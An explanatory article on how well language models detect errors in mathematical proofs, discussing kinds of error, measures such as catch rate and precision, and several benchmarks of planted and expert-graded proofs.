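# Using language models to find errors in proofs

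## Proofs, and errors of form and of meaning

A mathematical proof is an argument meant to show that a statement follows from others that mathematicians already accept. Proofs contain mistakes, some of which have remained in print for years. Authors, their colleagues and journal referees have traditionally looked for these mistakes, and people now also use language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar services. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. A user can give it a proof and ask what is wrong with it, and will get back either a list of supposed errors or a clean report, meaning that the model found none.

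The difficulty is how far a mathematician can rely on either answer. In *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*, Frieder, Berner and colleagues (2023) called the practice "helpful but not reliable" and expected models to focus more on the syntax of a proof than on its meaning. What this means in practice depends on what a written proof contains and how much the reader has to supply.

### Written proofs and formal derivations

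About a century ago, David Hilbert gave an exact definition of "proof". *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it in plain form. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, the last of which is the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ either belongs to a fixed set of axioms or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. For example, if line 7 is P and line 9 is P ⇒ Q, then line 10 may be Q. Anyone checking line 10 only needs to compare the shapes of the three lines, regardless of what P and Q are about. Logicians call such a list a derivation, or a formal proof.

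Mathematicians don't write papers this way. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of nobody who has submitted an article with proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system. DeDeo and Duede (2026) observe in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that the proofs in journals and textbooks mix ordinary language with symbols and leave many steps implicit out of necessity. Philosophers call these informal proofs, though "written proofs" is a plainer name.

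A written proof and its formal translation can differ greatly in size. DeDeo and Duede compare the two for a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in additive combinatorics. The written proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen statements labelled as a theorem, corollary, lemma or proposition. The formal version is in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every step. It has at least 910 declarations, which are named pieces of code that each state a result or a definition. If numbered formulas and prose definitions are also counted, the written proof has about a hundred items, still only a ninth as many as the formal one.

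According to Avigad (2019), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, the usual view since the early twentieth century is that a written proof, though far from a derivation itself, is correct if a derivation exists, whether or not anyone has written it out. Avigad also notes that derivations are long and fragile, so it is hard to see how people who never produce them could reliably meet a standard that depends on them. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, reject the usual view as an account of why proofs are valuable. They argue that mathematicians have learned a great deal from faulty proofs and would learn nothing from correct proofs of statements that interest nobody. Their objection is about what proofs are for, so it matters less to someone looking for errors, and even they grant that if nobody can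 formalise a proof, something odd is going on.

In practice, a referee asks only whether a competent reader could fill in what the author left out. Several works describe how much this demands of the reader. According to one of them, *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics Organized as a Network of Axiomatic Theories* (2018), the reader of a proof in the traditional style may have to deal with ambiguous notation, unstated assumptions and holes in the argument.

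*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) discusses the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in proofs. A gap is enthymematic if the author has worked through the missing step but omits it because the intended audience won't need it. The name comes from the enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. If the author never verified the step, the gap is untraversed, and occasionally it is universally untraversed, meaning that no mathematician has ever verified the step. Later interviews with mathematicians suggested that even universally untraversed gaps are mostly harmless, though perhaps not rare. Because all these gaps look the same on the page, a checker can find out whether a missing step can be supplied only by trying to supply it, which may require knowledge that the page does not contain.

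*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) gives an example of how specialised that knowledge can be. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that was stated to be positive semi-definite. A model checker rejected the proof because such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal. Experts had accepted the proof because people in that field take the diagonal to be strictly positive without saying so. The model's objection was reasonable on a literal reading, and a checker that never raises it will sometimes accept a real division by zero.

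### The judgement of 2023

Frieder and colleagues wrote their article to guide working mathematicians, in the year OpenAI released GPT-4. They were wary of asking a model for a whole proof, because one wrong statement can invalidate it. They reasoned that if each word has some independent chance of error, the chance of an error-free text shrinks exponentially with its length. (At an average of one error per thousand words, a text of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, and one of 3,000 words about 5%.) They recommended collaboration instead and listed four uses: searching the literature, suggesting ideas, checking proofs, and writing proofs with a human who corrects the draft.

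According to the entry on checking, language models are "helpful but not reliable" for finding errors. They are not guaranteed to find every error, but a mathematician can often confirm at once that an error they do find is real. They will likely favour syntactic over semantic correctness, and so overlook complex errors.

None of this was measured, and the sentence about syntax is a forecast, as the word "likely" shows. The article does report measurements of two January 2023 versions of ChatGPT and of GPT-4. Mathematicians rated the models' answers to 709 prompts to produce proofs, fill holes in proofs, recall definitions and theorems, and compute. No category of prompt involved finding a mistake. The closest category had 162 proofs with a hole in them, but there the model was told that something was missing and only had to supply it.

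The entry's point that real errors are easy to confirm depends little on how good the model is. If a model offers 1/x as a counterexample to a claim, the reader can test it in a few seconds. A report that finds no errors gives the reader nothing comparable to test. The forecast about syntax and meaning, by contrast, concerns the abilities of particular models and could fail with the next generation. It also fit a little awkwardly with the article's own findings. Frieder and colleagues reported that models struggled with arithmetic and that GPT-4 barely passed on symbolic integration, yet calculation slips are among the most superficial errors a proof can contain. Their entry on checking also did not discuss false alarms, where a model reports an error that isn't there, and each of these may take an expert an afternoon to rule out.

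### Two meanings of "syntactic" and "semantic"

The two words the forecast uses already had settled meanings in logic, where syntax concerns what one can derive by rules that operate on symbols alone, and semantics concerns what is true once the symbols have an interpretation. The philosopher Yehuda Rav drew on these meanings to contrast a derivation, which is a "syntactic object", with a proof in ordinary mathematical discourse, which has "irreducible semantic content". *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) discusses this contrast.

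Frieder and colleagues expected that attention to syntax would leave complex errors undetected. That would make little sense if they meant syntax as logicians do, because a perfect checker of syntax in that sense would let no invalid step through a derivation. For example, applying a theorem where its conditions fail is a syntactic fault in a derivation. No rule permits the line, so a mechanical checker will reject it without using the theorem's meaning. Their conclusion needs a looser sense of the words, in which syntax is the surface of the text and semantics is its content.

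The looser sense is the useful one for discussing model errors. A *syntactic error* is a mistake that a reader can see in the text or symbols without understanding the claims, such as a wrong letter, an undefined symbol or a slip in algebra. A *semantic error* is a step that reads well but is false or does not follow, which a reader can see only by understanding its terms. A *gap* is a step that may be true but that the proof does not sufficiently justify.

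Here is a short proof with two errors in it.

> *Claim.* Every continuous function f on the open interval (0,1) is bounded.
>
> *Proof.* By the extreme value theorem, f has a maximum M and a minimum m. Therefore |f(x)| ≤ max(|M|, |n|) for every x in (0,1).

The letter n is a syntactic error. The proof never introduces it, and the minimum is named m, so a reader who knows no calculus could spot the mismatch. Changing n to m fixes it.

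The claim is still false. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a *closed* bounded interval, one that includes its endpoints, attains a maximum and a minimum. The interval (0,1) excludes its endpoints, and the function 1/x is continuous on it but grows without bound as x approaches 0, so it has no maximum. The error is not visible in the wording, because the theorem is real and correctly named, and the last line would follow if the theorem applied. To catch the error, a reader has to recall a condition that the proof omits and check it against the interval in the claim. On [0,1], with m in place of n, the same two sentences are a correct proof.

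A gap would look different again. Suppose the author, now working on [0,1], adds, "If f is positive everywhere, then clearly 1/f is bounded too." This is true, but the author hasn't given the reason, which is that f attains its minimum m, so m is positive and 1/f never exceeds 1/m. Most readers would fill this in without noticing, though a first-year student might fairly be asked to write it out.

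The severity of an error is separate from how it is found. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate proofs written by models, and sorted the errors by their consequences. A fatal error invalidates the whole argument, while a recoverable one, such as a notation slip or a small omitted justification, can be fixed locally. One of their examples is a proof that the circle is the shortest closed curve enclosing a given area. The proof shows that any shortest curve would have to be a circle and concludes that the circle is shortest, without first showing that a shortest curve exists. The experts called this error fatal, and called an inconsistent sign convention four steps earlier recoverable. The missing existence claim is true, so in the terms above the fatal error is a gap.

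A syntactic error as small as one wrong sign can ruin a theorem. The derivative of f(x) = x − x³/3 is 1 − x², but suppose an author writes 1 + x². That expression is always positive, so the author concludes that f always increases and therefore never takes the same value twice. Every inference after the slip is valid, but the conclusion is false, since f is zero at both 0 and √3. Anyone who can differentiate can see the error in the text. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 because one sign error undid an argument in the first and a construction that the other two relied on. J. E. Littlewood, a leading analyst of the last century, admitted that he and a co-author had dropped a plus sign in a published proof, turning a sum into a product, and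 had argued on from the false formula, although their theorem was still true.

The line between a semantic error and a gap can also blur. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of all the numbers up to N. No number from 2 to N divides M. "Therefore M is prime", and since M is larger than N, this is a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede call the "therefore" incorrect, and it is incorrect as a general inference. For example, if N = 5, then M = 121, which is not divisible by any number from 2 to 5 but is 11 × 11.

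Yet the proof has assumed that no prime exceeds N. Under that assumption, if M were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than N, and the argument has just ruled those out, so M would be prime. A generous referee can treat the step as a gap that one sentence would fill, while a strict one can call it a false inference. A benchmark that asks experts to label proofs as sound or flawed has to choose one label for such cases.

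The theorem in this example is true, and Lean will accept a formal proof of it, but that formal proof would not show whether this written argument works. A checker that recognises a famous theorem as true still has to check the written proof.

### Measuring a checker

Three quantities describe how well a model checker does. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed proofs that it flags or, in studies that list individual errors, the share of known errors that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound proofs that it wrongly rejects. *Precision* is the share of its flags that point to real errors.

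The first two measures should be read together, because either is easy to perfect alone. A checker that rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, and one that accepts everything never raises a false alarm. Unlike those two, precision depends on what share of the proofs are flawed. The table shows one imaginary checker's results on two batches of 200 proofs. To keep the arithmetic simple, the checker raises one flag for each proof it rejects, and when the proof is flawed, the flag points to the real error.

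| | Half the proofs flawed | One in twenty flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs | 100 | 10 |
| Sound proofs | 100 | 190 |
| Flawed proofs flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Sound proofs rejected | 20 | 38 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80 of 100 flags (80%) | 8 of 46 flags (17%) |
| Clean reports on flawed proofs | 20 of 100 | 2 of 154 |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but four in five of its flags are worth an expert's time in the first and only one in six in the second. A clean report in the second column is wrong only about once in 77 times, mostly because so few of the proofs were flawed.

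A checker can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. In the proof above, it might complain about the letter n and overlook the open interval, which is the error that matters. Scoring only the verdict would count this as a success. Kong and colleagues report both this kind of score and a stricter one, which requires the checker to locate the error correctly and give the right reason. For each kind they also compute a Balanced F1, 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed proofs rejected and b is the share of sound proofs accepted. The imaginary checker would have a Balanced F1 of 80%, and one that rejects every proof would score zero.

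Papers on the subject often report true and false positives and negatives instead, and they define "positive" differently. Kong and colleagues count a sound proof as a positive, so their true negative rate is a catch rate. Sun counts a flawed proof as a positive and describes false negatives as "Accepting Invalid Proofs". *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) follows the same convention as Sun, so the false positive rates it reports, up to 37.3% on correct proofs for prompts tuned to detect errors, are false-alarm rates.

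| What the checker did | Positive means sound (Kong and colleagues) | Positive means flawed (Sun) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a flawed proof | true negative | true positive |
| Accepted a flawed proof | false positive | false negative |
| Rejected a sound proof | false negative | false positive |
| Accepted a sound proof | true positive | true negative |

The meaning of "positive" can change even within a paper. When Kong and colleagues turn from whole proofs to a checker's individual complaints, they call a complaint about a correct step a "false positive", so "positive" now means an error. A checker that accepts every proof has a false negative rate of zero by their convention for whole proofs, and of 100% by Sun's.

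## Experiments with planted errors

The most direct way to learn which mistakes a model catches is to introduce an error into a step of a correct solution and have the model check the result. The experimenter knows where the mistake is and what kind it is, so there is little room for dispute about whether the model found it. Including some solutions that are unchanged, or changed harmlessly, also gives a false-alarm rate. If the 2023 forecast was right, catch rates should be high for errors in symbols and low for steps that read well but are false.

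### Calculation errors in school problems

An early test had the opposite result. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions to school-level word problems so that each contained a single error of one of nine types. They used 100 solutions per type from each of two public collections, GSM8K and MathQA, for 1,800 in all. Three people checked a sample of 180 and found that GPT-4 had followed the instructions exactly in 92.5% of them.

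The models had four tasks: say whether a solution contained an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct it. Each task required the model to judge whether the solution was wrong, so Li and colleagues could average the catch rate over all four. The table shows this average for the two strongest models and its mean across six models.

| Planted error | GPT-4 | GLM-4 | Average of six models |
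|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 68.1% | 46.8% | 43.0% |
| Wrong count | 95.5% | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Value that differs from the question | 98.6% | 93.3% | 64.8% |
| Step that contradicts an earlier one | 93.4% | 85.9% | 61.7% |
| Missing step | 93.5% | 87.8% | 63.8% |
| Invented statement | 96.8% | 94.9% | 68.2% |
| Wrong unit conversion | 98.8% | 88.4% | 53.5% |
| Wrong operator | 98.8% | 94.9% | 68.2% |
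| Formula used where it does not apply | 99.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| All types | 93.7% | 85.9% | 60.5% |

Calculation errors were the hardest type to find, by a wide margin for the two best models. GPT-4 missed about a third of them but only one in 200 misapplied formulas. In the terms used here, a wrong calculation is a syntactic error and a misapplied formula is a semantic one, so this result is the reverse of what Frieder and colleagues expected.

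A likely reason is that some errors visible in the text still take work to detect. A reader can spot an undefined letter just by reading, but has to do the multiplication to see that 37 × 48 is 1,776 and not 1,766, and models of that period were poor at arithmetic. A formula for the wrong situation is easier to notice in a short school problem because it conflicts with the problem's wording. The forecast treated all surface errors as easy to find, which they were not, at least for GPT-4 in late 2023.

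The study has two weaknesses as evidence about proofs. First, all 1,800 solutions contained an error, so it couldn't measure how often models flag correct solutions. This matters for a model such as LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model that declared an error in 87% of the GSM8K solutions on the correction task but corrected only 7%. Second, word problems have numerical answers, so a model can solve the problem itself and compare results, which isn't possible when the task is to prove a given statement.

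### Handwritten solutions and harmless changes

Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, dealt with the missing controls. Their collection, FERMAT, has 2,244 solutions to 609 problems from grades 7 to 12. GPT-4o planted the changes, the researchers checked them, and 43 people copied the results out by hand and photographed them. There are five groups:

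| Group | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | 611 | copying 45 from the question as 54 |
| Conceptual | 609 | giving the area of a circle as 2πr |
| Notational | 255 | writing x2 for x² |
| Presentation | 429 | giving a length in kilograms |
| Superficial | 340 | writing f(t) = t² for f(x) = x² |

The superficial changes are harmless, and a good checker should accept them. FERMAT's categories could separate notation errors, which a reader can see at a glance, from arithmetic errors, which take recalculation to find. However, Nath and colleagues pooled the categories in their detection scores, so the study measures how well models detect errors overall, not which kinds they find.

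The nine models did poorly overall. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions accepted, so random guessing scores 0.5. When the models worked directly from the photograph, GPT-4o did best, with 0.65. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.67 when it first transcribed the handwriting. Several others scored within a few hundredths of 0.5.

Plain accuracy gives a different ranking, with GPT-4o-mini at 78% and the larger GPT-4o at only 51%. About 85% of the solutions contain a real error, so a model can score well on plain accuracy by rejecting most of them. The two measures together determine each model's catch rate and false-alarm rate. If c is the catch rate and s is the share of sound solutions accepted, then for GPT-4o (c + s)/2 = 0.65 and 0.85c + 0.15s = 0.51. This gives a catch rate of about 45% and a false-alarm rate of about 15%. The same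 calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives a catch rate of about 88% and a false-alarm rate of about 78%. GPT-4o-mini was rejecting nearly everything, and when Nath and colleagues read its explanations, they found that its reasons were often wrong.

Much of the difficulty came from reading the handwriting. On the harder task of locating the error, four models scored between 39% and 44% from photographs and between 59% and 66% from typed text. The typed-text scores are more relevant because most people who want a proof checked have it in typed form.

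Nath and colleagues also asked for corrected solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 76% of the time, although its detection scores imply that it caught only about half of the errors. The scoring accepted any valid solution, even one that used a different method, so a model could succeed by solving the problem afresh without finding the mistake. When Gemini had to detect the error, then locate it, then correct it, its success rate fell to 50%. A model that can prove a theorem may therefore still miss an error in someone else's proof of it.

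### Olympiad proofs

School exercises are mostly calculation. The closest test for full proofs is Trojan-Bench(H), which Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* It uses the six problems of the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), all of which ask for proofs. Each comes with a reference solution and a marking scheme that divides seven points among the parts of the argument. Ospanov and colleagues picked a target grade at random, then planted errors in the reference solution that should lower its grade to the target. They deducted more points for errors in steps that the rest of the proof depends on.

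The resulting set has 48 solutions. The researchers count 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications among the planted errors. Only the computational slips are clearly syntactic, and they are also the mildest, since they leave the main argument intact. This mixture is almost the opposite of FERMAT's, and a checker that looked only for surface errors would find little.

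Two annotators graded every solution independently. The main measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It is 1 when the grades are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The annotators' QWK was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, the newest from April 2026. In the *blind* setting, which 13 of the models and variants completed, the model received only the problem and the proof, much like a referee. In the *full* setting it also received the reference solution and the marking scheme. The table shows a selection. Each model's grade is the one it gave most often in 16 attempts, and "bias" is the model's grade minus the human grade, in points, averaged.

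| Grader | QWK, full | Bias, full | QWK, blind | Bias, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning at length | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | +1.35 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

No model matched the annotators. Averaging the 16 grades instead of taking the most common one raised the best score in the full setting to 0.69, and the best score in the blind setting was 0.53. Most models were too generous when they had the marking scheme. Without it, several became too harsh, so they must have made more false complaints, imposed heavier penalties, or both.

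All of the study's measures compare grades, so they cannot show whether a model caught misapplied theorems more often than computational slips. A model can also give a wrong grade either because it missed the error or because it found the error but misjudged how much damage it did. Ospanov and colleagues describe cases of both kinds.

One is a geometry proof for Problem 4, which the human graders gave 2 points out of 7. In the blind setting, Kimi K2.5 gave it 1.94 on average. A typical response identified several semantic errors, which were unsupported or false claims, such as that two parallel lines are perpendicular. In the full setting, the model gave the proof 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts. The marking scheme awards points for proving that a certain point is the centre of a circle. This result is stated in the proof as if proven, and the model accepted it, even though in the blind setting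 it rejected the steps leading to it.

Ospanov and colleagues explain this as matching on surface form. A line of a marking scheme names the tools of a correct proof, and a faulty proof that uses the same tools will contain the same words. For the smaller models this fits the 2023 forecast closely, except that the marking scheme seems to lead them to match on surface form, and without it they read the argument. Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 Mini and two Qwen models all agreed better with the human graders when they had less information.

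The researchers say that larger models avoid the effect because they take an early error into account when judging later steps. Their own example from Gemini 3 Pro suggests that this is not always true. The proof, for Problem 6, relies on Hall's theorem, which gives the condition under which every member of one group can have a distinct partner in another. The proof sets up the wrong groups, so the theorem does not help. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the faulty set-up but awarded full marks for the later steps that depended on it. Its grades averaged 5.25, while the human grade was 0.

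In another proof, for Problem 5, an index in a sum was off by one. The human graders gave 5 points because the induction hypothesis no longer applied directly. Gemini 3 Pro gave 7 in every attempt. In at least one attempt, it mentioned the index but dismissed it as "a minor typographical error". The model would get credit here in a count of caught errors, but an author who trusted its grade would have left the proof as it was.

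Grading each solution repeatedly did not help much with this, because Gemini 3 Pro gave the same grade all 16 times for 38 of the solutions. Ospanov and colleagues therefore built MABGrader, which forces disagreement by having the model write the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7. The model then acts as a judge and rates how strong each case is. MABGrader chooses which case to rate next using a standard rule for "bandit" problems, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines. The rule favours cases with high ratings so far and cases with few ratings. If two grades tie, MABGrader gives the lower one.

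With 16 ratings per proof, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from +1.38 to +0.34. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's QWK from 0.30 to 0.57. The bandit rule mainly reduced the number of ratings needed, since rating every case five times without the rule gave Qwen3.5-27B a QWK of 0.56. The improvement came mostly from making the model argue for low grades as well as high ones. The method needs a reference solution, so it cannot be used on a new theorem.

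### Slips and invalid steps in a formal language

Deciding whether the wrong index was a typing slip or a mathematical error took judgement, and the human graders and the model disagreed. In a formal language, a program can tell the two apart. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use two very small formal languages: a notation for proofs in propositional logic, whose rules fit in a short prompt, and bare equations. The letters have no meaning, so knowledge of a subject can't help or mislead. A program can class a missing bracket as a slip of form and inferring P from P ⇒ Q and Q as an invalid step, however neatly the model writes it.

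Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran 24 models on the 15 tasks of their benchmark, ProofGrid. When a model writes a proof, a program ignores small deviations of form and records the first substantive error, which shows what mistakes models make in their own proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the leading models often plan a proof surprisingly well but then get individual steps wrong. Models also vary a great deal in their ability to write these proofs. On one of the basic writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%.

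Models can often recognise mistakes that they make themselves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou took faulty inferences from proofs that models had written and looked at how the same models judged those inferences in isolation. The models often rejected steps they had used in their own proofs. Even the strongest models did this, including on tasks where they scored highly. This is encouraging for proof checking, but it also means that a model's verdict on a step can depend on where the step appears, and a checker normally has to judge a step in the middle of a proof.

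ProofGrid also tests checking directly. In three of its tasks, a model judges proofs in propositional logic, and a fourth uses equations. One of the propositional tasks belongs to a group that the researchers made much harder than the rest. A short program could check these proofs perfectly, but a model that has to answer in one go would need to design, write and debug that program on the spot, so in practice it has to follow the argument. These tasks isolate the ability to see whether one line follows from others, without testing the recall of unstated conditions that the open-interval example required.

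### Planted and natural errors

Convenience affects which errors researchers plant. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often, partly because these are easier to control and to "spot right away". An error that a proof's own author overlooked is likely to be harder to spot.

If an experimenter plants an error by changing one line of a correct solution and keeping the rest, the later lines still follow from the original line and no longer fit the altered one. A checker can find this mismatch without understanding either line. FERMAT deliberately includes 80 solutions with such a mismatch, in which a later step silently corrects a wrong one, and 108 in which the error carries forward, as Littlewood's dropped plus sign did.

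The sets are also small once divided by type. Trojan-Bench(H) has only eight computational slips, so a model that catches 69% of such slips in general would catch all eight about one time in twenty. The 48 solutions come from six problems, so a model that happens to be good at one problem has an advantage on about eight solutions. The collection of Li and colleagues has 200 solutions of each type, which is enough to compare types, but its problems are elementary and the models tested on it are old.

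Subtle errors planted in otherwise correct proofs seem to be harder to grade than the failures in proofs that models write. Ospanov and colleagues ran two Qwen models on ProofBench, a separate collection of competition proofs that models wrote and experts graded. With a reference solution and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-9B had a QWK of 0.70 there, against 0.02 on solutions with planted errors, and Qwen3.5-27B had 0.80 against 0.36. Part of the gap may come from the spread of grades, since hopeless and perfect attempts are easy to tell apart, which raises any grader's QWK.

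The two skills overlap. The researchers trained both models further on solutions in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted errors, then tested them again on ProofBench. The smaller model's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79 with the reference material and from 0.47 to 0.53 without it. The larger model's score barely changed, going from 0.80 to 0.81 with the material and from 0.49 to 0.48 without it.

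## Expert-graded proofs written by models

Language models now write many proofs, and these contain errors that nobody planted. Since 2025, several research groups have asked experts to grade such proofs and then compared other models' verdicts with the grades. The first benchmarks used competition problems, and later ones include doctoral-level problems.

### Verdicts on competition proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and accepted 43%. Of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs that the researchers analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

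Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which makes p about 5%. The real error rate could be higher, since two judges who overlook the same error also agree.

On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the experts' verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority verdict of five attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models can judge proofs about as well as people do, which is a fair conclusion for the best models on this kind of problem. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof.

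Three of the four models compared were also worst at judging proofs they had written themselves. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, against 85% to 88% of those by other models. Someone who drafts a proof with one model would probably do better to check it with another.

### Why a gold-medal system scored 50%

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower score later that year in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They built IMO-GradingBench while working on Gemini Deep Think, the Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. The benchmark contains 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 olympiad problems, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. The checker sees only the problem and the solution, and chooses one of four labels: Correct (7 points), Almost (4 to 6), Partial (1 to 3) or Incorrect (0). The gold-medal system chose the experts'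 label 50.2% of the time, and o3 did best at 54.0%.

Guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so 50% is a better result here than it would be for a yes-or-no verdict. On the Open Proof Corpus, where the only options were correct and incorrect, o3's verdicts matched the experts' on 83.1% of proofs. Some of the wrong labels were also close to the correct ones. When Luong and colleagues converted the labels back to points, the gold-medal system had the smallest average error of the five they tested.

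Graders are especially unreliable on solutions of middling quality. *Hyperagents* (2026) examines ProofAutoGrader, which Luong and colleagues built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The grader marked 91.7% of the correct solutions as correct, but it marked 98 of the "Almost" solutions as correct and 27 as incorrect.

Scores on IMO-GradingBench are much higher when the checker only has to pass or fail each solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave models a reference solution and counted 6 or 7 points as a pass. On a sample of 200 solutions, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Failing every solution would have scored 71.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open model, agreed with the experts on 87.3% of all 1,000 solutions. Its precision and recall imply that it failed about 90% of the solutions the experts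 failed and passed about 81% of those they passed.

Models can do nearly as well without a reference solution. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* reports balanced accuracy from 76.6% for a small Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on IMO-GradingBench and two other olympiad collections. The small models scored lower mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. All these models are newer than the gold-medal system, so the improvement over 50% may come partly from better models and partly from an easier task.

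### Finding the wrong step

Knowing that a proof is wrong is of limited use to its author if the checker cannot locate the error. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts label individual steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, which cover 80 recent competition problems and contain 1,860 steps. The experts accepted 58% of the steps. They rejected a step if it was wrong, lacked sufficient support, or relied on an earlier error.

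GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on whole solutions. Its balanced accuracy fell to 70.6% when it had to identify the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell further, from 85.7% to 52.5%. Both did better at finding the first wrong step when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first rejected one, reaching 76.7% and 66.1%. Even then, the models often detected that a solution was wrong but failed to locate its first error.

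The weak checkers failed by accepting almost everything. Judging from its two summary scores on individual steps, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only 14% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues also read the output of Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model. It accepted without comment a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro took an equality it had shown only at a single point and used it as an identity between polynomials. The wording of the step looks normal, so this is the sort of error that Frieder and colleagues, writing in 2023, expected models to overlook.

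### University-level proofs

VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues released in 2026 as part of *AdvancedMathBench*, extends the test to undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. It has 888 proofs that models wrote for problems from course examinations, doctoral qualifying examinations, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. They recorded both because a model's proof often has a minor slip well before the fatal error, and a benchmark that recorded only the first error would reward a checker for finding the slip.

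The proofs are harder to judge than a random sample. The researchers had a mid-sized model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each candidate proof repeatedly and kept those on which its verdicts varied, which removed proofs that were plainly right or wrong. The scores are therefore likely to be lower than the same checkers would get on typical model-written proofs, and they probably understate Intern-S2-Preview-35B's ability the most.

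The scoring rule is also strict, counting a proof as sound only if the experts found no error in it. One wrong sign convention makes a proof flawed even if the argument still works, and the scores don't separate such proofs from fatally flawed ones. About 415 of the 888 proofs were flawed by this rule, a figure inferred from the number of mistakes that two of the models made.

The table gives the results for nine of the eleven models and settings tested. "Xhigh" is GPT-5.5's highest reasoning effort setting. The last two columns also take the checker's reasons into account.

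| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Score on flawed proofs, with reasons | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 50.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 43.0 | 58.5 |
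| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0 | 51.0 |

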